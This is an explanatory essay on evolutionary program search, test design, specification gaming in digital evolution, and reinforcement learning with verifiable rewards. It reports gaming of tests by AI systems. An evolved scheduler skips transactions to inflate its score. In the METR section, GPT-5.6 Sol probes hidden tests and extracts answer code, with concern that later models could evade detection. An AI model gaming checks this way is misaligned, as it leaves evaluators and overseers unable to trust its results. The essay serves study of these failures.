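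*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a larger study by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answers in most cases and found better ones in several. The mathematicians noticed that a good formulation of the problem, or a hint about a relevant theorem, could determine whether AlphaEvolve improved on a known result or got stuck.

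In 2026 Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve on Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that must appear in any large enough network. For example, R(3,13) is the smallest number of people that guarantees either three who all know one another or 13 who are all strangers. A network of 60 people with neither pattern proves that this number is at least 61. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found such a network, raising the lower bound from 60 to 61. It also raised the lower bounds of four other Ramsey numbers by one each. The gains are small, but anyone can check them. Mathematicians had usually needed to design a special search program for each new bound.

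### Does the search or the model deserve the credit?

These results come from a strong language model, a large number of attempts, an evolutionary loop and a test that people designed. The results alone don't show how much each contributed. A fair comparison would give the same model the same budget but have it make every attempt from scratch.

In theory, either starting from scratch each time or using a loop that builds on earlier attempts could be faster. Suppose a good program needs five separate ideas, each with a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in an attempt. If they appear independently, one attempt in 3.2 million has all five. A loop that can recognise and keep each idea needs about 100 attempts to find them one at a time. But if the model already writes the complete solution one time in 50, starting from scratch will usually succeed just as quickly, and the loop only adds complications.

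Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made this comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and a budget of $20 per method per problem. AlphaEvolve is not publicly available, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. They compared it with repeated sampling, which generates many separate programs with the model and takes the best. They also tried a sequential version, which generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and generates another batch. It uses scores only to pick the best program at the end.

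Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 of the 9 problems, and the sequential version did so on 6. Four of the problems show how much the results varied:

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres touching another in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
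| Placing points so that the smallest triangle between them is large | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| An uncertainty inequality, from the mathematics of waves | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, so its column is only for reference. On the sphere problem, all three low-budget methods were very far from the known record. That gap could come from the budget, the starting program or the search, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

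How people set up a problem often mattered more than which method they used. For the uncertainty inequality, all the methods had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to search. Every method then reached 0.3482 with the same budget, an improvement about twenty times as large as the search had achieved on its own. The wording of prompts mattered too. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles contains expert advice, such as putting larger circles near the centre. It matched its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description.

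The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 a problem, so its score of 6 out of 9 could easily have been different. They found similar results on ten difficult optimisation tasks, such as scheduling, where both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Bias against ShinkaEvolve seems unlikely, since its developer, Sakana AI, employs one of the researchers and hosted another as an intern.

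Their results from machine-learning competitions are more favourable to building on earlier work. Each method had 24 hours to produce a program that makes predictions from data. Plain repeated sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such tasks, in only 2 of 10 competitions, while the sequential version did so in 6. This suggests that seeing earlier programs helped, even if the method didn't select the best ones.

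Another task was to design a procedure for answering competition maths questions with several calls to a small language model. A design's score depended heavily on luck, and the searches tended to pick the luckiest designs. The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on new questions. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer did better than any procedure the standard searches found.

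### Evidence for the full loop

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, found that the details of the evolutionary loop matter. Their system, CodeEvolve, evolves separate populations of programs ("islands"), keeps an archive of different kinds of program, and prompts the model with a program's ancestors and other successful programs. They compared it with a simpler evolutionary loop and with no evolution, where the model repeatedly received only the original prompt and starting program. All three used the same open-weight language model.

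The full system did best on average on every problem tested. When packing 32 circles into a square, it was the only one of the three to beat AlphaEvolve's published result. With 26 circles, the simpler loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it. On the 32-circle problem, showing the model other successful programs without a program's ancestors was enough to beat AlphaEvolve, but showing it only the ancestors was not. This fits Gurkan and colleagues' findings, since a model shown only a program's ancestors has less to prompt it to try a new approach.

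The disagreement with Gideoni and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Assumpção and colleagues did their most detailed tests on packing circles, where plain sampling also lost to ShinkaEvolve in the $20 comparison. Gradual refinement may help more on this problem than on others. CodeEvolve's tests also used a much smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the programs for the simple methods. A weaker model might need more help from the loop because it rarely writes a complete solution at once, although neither study tested this directly.

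Assumpção and colleagues also compared CodeEvolve with ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, using the same model and budget. CodeEvolve found the best solution on 6 of 9 problems. They designed CodeEvolve themselves, so this is weaker evidence than an independent comparison, and they ran each system only three times. With the cheap model, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's published result for packing 26 circles at a cost of about $6. With Gemini, a better proposer, it needed fewer than half as many calls but cost about $35.

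Vlaskin and Altmann removed parts of their own loop as well. The best score during evolution dropped when every proposal started from the original program, when the system chose parents at random instead of by score, and when it had no islands. But they ran each version only once because of the cost, so luck could account for some of the differences.

### Why one run is not enough

A single run can be misleading when results vary. Suppose one method always scores 10, while another usually scores 8 but scores 15 in one run out of ten. The first has a higher average, but over 40 runs the second has a 98.5 per cent chance of reaching 15 at least once. A researcher who needs only one good program should therefore prefer the second.

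Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, showed that this happens in practice. They ran three evolutionary methods, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks, including packing circles and planning how to send data cheaply between cloud computing centres. For each method and task, they launched 40 separate runs (seeds) of 200 iterations each. The same language model made all the proposals. From these records, they could calculate each method's average performance with any smaller number of runs or iterations.

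On the cloud task, EvoX was the worst method with one run and the best with 40, while OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. On a geometry task, EvoX also overtook AdaEvolve as the number of runs increased. A researcher who ran each method once, as is usual, could therefore have picked the wrong winner on both tasks.

The best way to divide a fixed budget varied just as much. On a task about distributing work among computers that serve language models, a tenth of the full budget was best divided into 4 runs of 196 iterations for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 for OpenEvolve. On another task, AdaEvolve stopped benefiting from extra iterations after 40, so the remaining 160 would have been better used for new runs. Oved and colleagues could find the best division only after running everything, and they say predicting it beforehand is still an open problem.

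Their highest score turned out to be a cheat. The task was to put 100 database transactions in an order that would finish as quickly as possible, and the score was

1,000,000 ÷ (1 + finishing time)

The best valid program in the comparison finished in 227 units of time and scored 4,386. One of AdaEvolve's programs finished in 46 and scored 21,277, about four times as high as any earlier result. It did this by scheduling only one of the 100 transactions. The test checked that the program's list had no repeats or gaps in its own numbering, but not that it included all 100 transactions.

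Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick. OpenEvolve's best program used a milder version, dropping about 45 transactions from one of the three workloads. Only EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction. The researchers kept the official scores in their rankings, so AdaEvolve's apparent victory on this task is not evidence that it can write good schedulers. More runs also give a search more chances to find a flaw in a carelessly written test, and with only one run AdaEvolve would probably have missed this one.

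### Is it all sampling?

In *The Little Scientist* (2026), the independent researcher Travis Smith drew the most sceptical conclusion about loops. Smith built a system that made a language model follow something like the scientific method. The model had to write down a hypothesis, predict a score, change the program, test it, and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. If it got stuck, a second agent suggested a completely different way of looking at the problem.

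The task was to write a program that finds short patterns in DNA where particular proteins attach. On data for 132 proteins, one of the resulting programs scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was also about 11 times faster. Smith then tested whether the scientific method contributed to this result. He compared ten versions of the loop, most of them with some part removed or changed, and ran each version ten times, with 15 rounds per run. For comparison, he collected about 200 separate attempts by the same model and calculated the best score to expect from 15 of them.

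Seven of the ten versions failed to beat this blind sampling. The full scientific procedure averaged 0.80, well below the 0.85 expected from sampling, and used seven or eight times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the versions that required the model to predict scores, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32 to 61 per cent of the time, and this rate didn't improve during a run. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic.

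The count of seven depends on which separate attempts the loops are compared with. Smith sampled separate attempts using two sets of instructions, and only one loop did clearly better than those from the second set. It was the simplest loop, giving the model only the problem, the rules for the test, the starting program and the latest attempt. It averaged 0.89 and used less than half as many tokens as 15 separate attempts, so keeping something from the last round seemed to help. But Smith never collected separate attempts with this minimal prompt, so some of the improvement may have come from the shorter instructions.

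The advantage disappeared on new data. On 53 sets of real DNA not used in the loops, the best program from the simplest loop scored 0.874, the best from a single blind attempt 0.876, and the best from the full procedure 0.877. The loops had partly overfitted to the 15 cases used for scoring. In one run, a program from the middle of the run scored 0.844 on the real DNA, while a later one with a much better score in the loop scored only 0.699.

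Smith concludes that the model was not reasoning its way to new knowledge, and that such systems work by "sampling, selection, and remixing" what training has already put into the model. This is one independent researcher's study, mainly of one task and with one language model, though he registered his plans in advance and reported his changes to them. It is good evidence that his elaborate instructions didn't help, but much weaker evidence against evolutionary loops. Three open evolutionary systems reached about the same level as the best blind attempts on the real DNA. One run scored 0.882, higher than any of those attempts, but two repeats scored only 0.805 and 0.702.

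It is also hard to say what a model already contains. Smith estimated this from the best of 197 blind attempts, but another thousand might well have found something better. A language model gives almost any short program at least a tiny probability, so in that sense it contained the 48-multiplication method before AlphaEvolve started. But a solution with a probability of one in a trillion is impractical to find by sampling alone. If a loop can reach it in a few thousand steps by keeping partial successes, it seems fair to say that the search discovered it, even if the model was likely to suggest each step.

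## What the test rewards and what it cannot tell apart

Selection improves whatever the test measures, which may differ from what the person who wrote the test wanted. A recent example is the scheduling program that earned a record score by skipping 99 of its 100 transactions. Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures had told each other similar stories for decades before *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 of them from the people involved.

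### Creatures that fell instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move over land. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that moved its joints, and both could evolve. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or a snake-like wriggle, but at first he got tall, stiff creatures that fell over, and some that somersaulted to travel further. A tall creature moves quite fast as it falls, and he scored that speed the same way as walking speed. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to collapse before he started measuring.

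Correcting a score doesn't always work the first time. Peter Krcah tried to breed creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored them by how high they lifted the block that had started nearest the ground, which a tower can't do by standing still. Some of the new winners had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which scored nearly ten times as well as the earlier jumps.

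Computer code evolves in the same way. GenProg evolves repairs to faulty programs, and researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used it on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. Their tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's version returned an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, adapted to frequent mutations while he prevented them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, timed the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop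 copying when they received those inputs.

He then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. The organisms kept getting faster because some now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking real copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

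Lehman and colleagues describe these organisms as playing dead, but the organisms did not need to represent a test or an examiner. Among the fast mutants, only those that happened to stop copying when those inputs appeared stayed in the population.

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is a less obvious case, since it did what he wanted. He used a chip whose connections software can rearrange, and scored circuits by how well they distinguished a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations he had a circuit that did this perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled components that weren't connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because those components had been influencing it through subtle electromagnetic effects. A human designer would probably never have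 thought of using these effects and would have wanted the circuit to work on other chips, but Thompson's test covered only one chip.

The collection can't show how often such things happen, because its editors chose the best stories from 90 submissions. They think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. They compare it to the problem of institutions relying on a single number, which is described by Goodhart's law or Campbell's law.

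Some of the surprises were real discoveries. One team searched for the fastest way for a six-legged robot to walk, given how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground, but a simulated one flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a success because the team wanted as many different gaits as possible, but in another experiment the same result might have been a loophole to close.

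### Can selection favour one of two inseparable traits?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought a related problem was fatal to the theory of natural selection. His 2007 essay in the London Review of Books, *Why Pigs Don’t Have Wings*, accepts Darwin's account of how species are related and objects only to selection as the explanation. He developed the argument with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in the book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They hoped their criticism would do to Darwin's theory what Chomsky's had done to Skinner's. In *What Darwin Got Wrong Update for the paperback edition*, they repeat that Darwin and Skinner both looked for explanations in the relation between organisms and their surroundings.

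Suppose every green insect in a population has a green gut, and every brown insect has a brown gut. If the green insects leave more offspring, green skin and green guts spread equally fast. A biologist might say that selection favoured green skin, but Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that this claim depends on what would have happened to an insect with green skin and a brown gut. No such insect ever lived, and selection can't respond to organisms that only might have existed. They conclude that nothing in the process picks out the skin rather than the gut, so biologists can't explain the change by saying that selection favoured one over the other.

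The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith answers with a similar example in *It Got Eaten*. A bird ate a brown insect that it saw because the insect's skin stood out against the leaves. The colour of the insect's gut made no difference. The same can be true of a thousand insects, in which case skin colour caused the difference in survival and gut colour was only correlated with it. Once we know this, we can work out how the imaginary insect would have fared, but we didn't need the imaginary insect to learn it. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, among other critics, also replied that one of two correlated traits can cause reproductive success while the other does not.

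Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini told Block and Kitcher that they had never denied this. They argued that selection itself still doesn't distinguish between the traits, and that it could do so only with something more, perhaps a special law of nature about adaptation. Godfrey-Smith replies that there is nothing more for selection to do. A trait is "selected for", in the sense biologists need, if it helped organisms survive and reproduce. He adds that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini rightly warn against treating selection as an agent, but then seem to do so themselves when they ask how selection could tell the traits apart.

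The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because the theory needs only causes, and biologists can often find them by studying how an animal lives and dies. But while causes can explain why the green insects spread, selection still cannot separate skin colour from gut colour if the two always occur together. Green guts will then spread even if they are slightly harmful, provided that the benefit of green skin outweighs the harm. Someone who wanted green guts and bred the insects by skin colour would get good results until some insects had green skin without green guts.

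### Behaviours that get the same score

People who design tests are often in that breeder's position. If two behaviours score the same on every case in a test, selection by that test can't favour either, however long it runs.

In one experiment from the 2018 collection, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn. Each simulated agent met a series of objects and was rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The researchers changed which objects were edible each generation, so that agents had to learn this during their lives. Some networks scored very well with almost no connections, although they ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every second object, using only its most recent reward to track the alternation.

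On that test, a network that had learned which objects were food and one that merely alternated could both score perfectly. The researchers told them apart by shuffling the order of the objects. A million more alternating sequences would not have helped, because extra cases can distinguish two networks only if the networks behave differently on them.

Even a thorough test can fail to distinguish between many different rules. Suppose a rule gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of ten true-or-false conditions, which makes 1,024 combinations. If the test includes 1,000 of them, the rule can give any answers on the remaining 24 and still get a perfect score. That leaves 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, different rules with perfect scores.

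The proposer affects which of these a search finds. The alternating networks needed very few connections, so they were probably much easier to reach than networks that learned. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici saw a similar effect when they evolved two-wheeled robots that drove towards a light. The textbook solution steers smoothly by making small corrections to the left and right, but many of their robots reached the light by spinning. Spinning occupied a very large part of the search space, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance between the connections and occupied a tiny part. Spinning was also more reliable, since it still worked at high speeds, coped better with differences between robots and got stuck in corners less often. That was lucky, because the most common solution to a test isn't guaranteed to work best elsewhere.

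### When the score points the wrong way

A test can identify the right answer perfectly and still lead a search away from it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. You have to push them together first, so a search that rewards pulling them apart will never free them. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary search that follows the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. Deception is worse than the flat ground that troubled Minsky, because the score favours dead ends.

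Kenneth Stanley noticed the importance of indirect routes while using Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. He was varying a picture of an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and after a few more choices he had a picture of a car. Someone trying to make a car would hardly have chosen an alien face as a step towards it.

This gave him the idea of novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. He and Joel Lehman tested it with simulated robots in mazes. Each robot had a neural network that received its distance from nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal, and steered accordingly. In one version of the search, robots scored higher the closer they finished to the goal. In the other, the score was

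novelty = (1/k) × sum of the distances to the k nearest earlier results

where each result was the place a robot had finished, and the distance was the squared distance between two such places. The comparison included the current population and an archive of robots that had been unusual when they first appeared. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal so that it knew when to stop, but this didn't affect which robots it selected. As a control, a third version gave every robot a random score.

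| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 39 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs | – |

Novelty search needed an average of about 18,000 evaluations to solve the medium maze, compared with 56,000 when robots were rewarded for closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it, and rewarding closeness worked no better than scoring robots at random. Robots gathered in the dead ends nearest the goal, and any that set off on the right route lost points. The paper reports three successes for rewarding closeness in the hard maze, but a later passage gives four.

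Rewarding novelty works in an enclosed maze because robots can finish in only so many places. Once they have reached all the easy ones, they have to get around the walls to do something new. When two outer walls were removed, a robot could score well by wandering into the empty space in a slightly new direction, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then found the goal in only 5 per cent of runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, so this failure isn't a reason to go back to it.

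How the robots are described matters as well as the size of the space. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its position at 200 moments, using 400 numbers instead of two, novelty search did about as well as before. It did much worse when they described a robot only by its distance from the goal, solving the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. A robot stuck in a dead end and another halfway along the correct route can be equally far from the goal, in which case the search treated them as the same.

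So novelty search still depends on someone's knowledge of the problem. The researchers no longer had to say which places were better, but they still had to choose place as the thing to compare. That choice is easy in a maze and much harder for something like mathematical proofs, which can differ in endless uninteresting ways.

Much of the evidence also comes from mazes that researchers designed to be deceptive. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that rewarding progress towards the goal never solved its most deceptive maze in 100 runs, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still uses such mazes as a standard test. These results show how badly an obvious score can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary problems. Outside mazes, Lehman and Stanley used novelty search to evolve two-legged simulated robots that walked further than those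 selected for distance. AlphaEvolve keeps the best program of each kind, a compromise that protects variety while still using the score.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

Loopholes make it hard to evolve a system, and also to measure a finished one. METR (2026), a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

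The model often improved its score by exploiting faults in the tests or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it added code to its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested using the same basic software, though it thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

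METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval then ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (over five years of full-time work) because METR had no data left for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

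METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest comes from counting cheating as failure, though the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. The highest comes from counting cheating as success, though the model had avoided the problems, and it lies far beyond the task lengths that METR can measure reliably. METR had to rely on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

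METR was measuring the model rather than selecting it, so the cheating doesn't by itself show that training had rewarded cheating. METR found it fairly reassuring that the model's faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might be more concerned, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Ofria's organisms show how simply this can happen, since a filter that removes only what it detects leaves the rest to multiply.

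### Who supplies the test

Writing a good test can take experts a long time, even in mathematics. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, studied people who use AlphaEvolve. The company's own experts usually began with a clear aim, such as fitting as many spheres as possible around another. They still spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For the sphere problem, they did better by asking for a program that searched for good arrangements within a time limit than by asking for the arrangement itself.

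The researchers built some of this knowledge into a new interface and gave it to 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe. In three months, the mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. They rarely ran only one experiment on a problem. One participant's records show a series of short runs, with changes to the set-up between them, before any run that lasted several days.

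One mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few high-dimensional planes as possible. AlphaEvolve quickly found the easy solutions and then made no progress, because the score did not show whether a new idea was nearly right. Partial credit for cutting most of the edges could have helped, but the mathematician warned that cutting 99 per cent of them might be a very different problem from cutting them all, so partial credit could lead the search into a dead end. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each uncut edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but complete ones would still score higher.

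The mathematicians also had to look for loopholes. One program defined its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. An AI agent in the interface checked each set-up for known loopholes and caught many before a run began, but new ones kept appearing. People often found them by looking at pictures of the results rather than reading the programs, which could be over a thousand lines long.

The study doesn't measure how much the experts' work contributed, because nobody ran the same problems without the experts. The researchers also helped to develop the system they were evaluating, and the participants had few limits on computing time. Still, several of the mathematicians published papers on what they found, so their methods evidently could produce real results. Someone who didn't understand the mathematics probably couldn't have designed the scores or noticed when a high score was meaningless.

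Mathematics also suits this kind of search unusually well, because a computer can check many of its results exactly. Bäuerle and colleagues expect that fields without automatic checks will need further research. If a person has to judge every candidate, the search becomes very slow. An AlphaEvolve experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, and reviewing 20,000 of them at one minute each would take more than eight working weeks.

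The alternative is a score that stands in for expert judgement, which can mislead a search just as saccharin misleads an animal's sense of taste. Marc Schoenauer tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, using a standard criterion from geology as the score. Evolution produced layouts with excellent scores, but an expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them. The criterion had apparently worked for geologists because they would never have considered such chaotic layouts.

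People can also share the work of selection with a computer. In 1999 Peter Bentley and a group of musicians evolved short pieces of dance music, which a program scored by their resemblance to number-one hits. A musician then listened to the results and chose which to combine. This works if the automatic score leaves a manageable number of candidates and the person can recognise a good one. A musician can do that in seconds, but a doctor can't tell by looking at a treatment whether patients will live longer. If each trial takes five years, ten rounds of selection take fifty years, however good the proposals are.

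## Trial and error in the training of language models

Developers improve language models after pretraining by trial and error on problems with known answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model proposes whole solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful solutions more likely. A computer can check the answer to a sum in a fraction of a second, so a model can make millions of attempts in less time than a doctor needs to test one treatment.

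### Comparing each attempt with the group

The most common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model first writes a group of solutions to the same problem, often eight or more. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then works out how much better or worse each solution did than the rest of its group, using a formula that Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) give in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*:

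advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Finally, the policy-gradient rule adjusts the parameters, with the advantage in place of the raw reward. Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

For example, if two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 2.65 and the others −0.38, so a rare success has a larger effect. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the computation needed to train that model.

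Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any useless detours in a correct solution. But such detours should also appear in wrong solutions, where training discourages them, so much of this effect should cancel out over many groups.

If all eight solutions are wrong, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from them. The advantages are also 0 if all eight are right. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has only a 15 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer in a group of eight, so it learns nothing from about 85 per cent of the groups. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, it learns from only about one group in 1,250.

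Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues found that training can stall in this way (*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained a model to write programs in Q, a terse language used in finance, with little public code. The model solved none of the test problems before training. With GRPO it learned to write valid Q 89 per cent of the time, but its programs passed all their tests on only 5 per cent of problems. Even this probably depended on partial credit, because the researchers rewarded a program for each test it passed.

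Agashe and colleagues then added two worked examples to half the training prompts and gradually reduced this share to zero. The final model solved 26.3 per cent of the problems without any examples in the prompt. The test was the same in both cases, but the examples made the model's early proposals good enough to learn from. With a different training algorithm, the method greatly improved results on three of five puzzle tasks but worsened them on the other two.

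Shi and colleagues dealt with the same problem by showing a copy of the model the right answer and asking it to reason its way there. The model then trained on the copy's predictions. After ten hours of training, this method scored 82.9 per cent on a set of chemistry questions, compared with 73.9 per cent for GRPO. On physics questions the gap was much smaller, at 76.4 per cent to 74.8.

### What pass@k can and can't show

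A model's average accuracy, or pass@1, doesn't show whether training gave it new abilities or made it use its old ones more reliably. Researchers therefore also let the model try each problem many times, both before and after training, and compare its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers collect n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are right. The usual estimate is

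pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. With four attempts, one of them right, there are six ways to choose two and three of these contain no right answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − 1/4)² gives 0.44, and this shortcut is too low on average. Researchers then average the result over all the problems.

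When k is large, pass@k hardly distinguishes a weak model from a good one. A model that solves a problem only 2 per cent of the time will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with probability

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, meaning the model before this kind of training, solves the first 20 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent. After training, the model solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 11 to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100 per cent to 50. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has lost a solution that the base model could find.

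### Does training add ability?

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case that real models behave like this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but worse with many attempts. Yue's team also analysed the models' reasoning, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Yue and colleagues concluded that current training mainly helps a model find, in fewer attempts, solutions it could already reach.

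*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs and how they failed, reports a similar result from a small experiment. Verma trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning for 200 steps and tested it on 30 maths problems. The share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose by 2.1 percentage points, while the share solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve. Verma concluded that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model without expanding its abilities, and cancelled a longer run as a result.

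Pass@64 fell by only one problem, from 20 solved to 19. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail to solve it in 64 attempts more often than not, so losing one could easily be chance. The ten unsolved problems are also weak evidence. If training had made one in ten such problems solvable, a sample of ten would still contain none of them 35 per cent of the time. Verma accepts that the test is small and calls the result decisive only for this set-up. The result came from one model, one training recipe and one set of problems, so it adds very little to the general case.

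Verma also notes that longer and more varied training might give different results. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve, a claim that a run of 200 steps can't test. Verma describes their recipe as more training steps, a wider range of tasks and occasional resets of the reference model, which is an earlier copy of the model. Training discourages the model from moving too far from this copy.

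There is good reason to think longer training could matter. Suppose a problem needs two steps, and the base model gets each of them right 1 per cent of the time. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is about 2.5 per cent, and a group of eight attempts will almost never contain a success. If training on easier problems raises the chance of getting each step right to one half, the model will solve the problem a quarter of the time. Then 90 per cent of groups will contain at least one success, and training can improve the combination directly. Minsky proposed a series of gradually harder problems for much the same reason.

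Yuan and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that models learn new skills by composing old ones. A model may be able to reverse a word, and to replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, but fail when it has to do both. If rewarding successful combinations teaches it how to combine operations in general, it has learned something it couldn't have learned from either operation alone. A critic could reply that the base model always had some tiny chance of getting the combination right, but if that counts as already having the skill, no training could ever add one.

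Another objection is that pass@k counts lucky answers. Many of these studies use problems from the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. A model that narrowed the answer down to 100 equally likely numbers without solving the problem, then guessed among them, would succeed 92 per cent of the time. Luck may help base models more than trained ones, because their answers vary more. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave 9.4 different answers on average, compared with 8.0 after training.

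This weakens the inference from a high pass@256 to a real ability, but it doesn't show that the base models' successes were mostly luck. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would help settle the question, though it takes far more work. Training has the same weakness, since GRPO rewards a lucky correct answer as much as a well-reasoned one.

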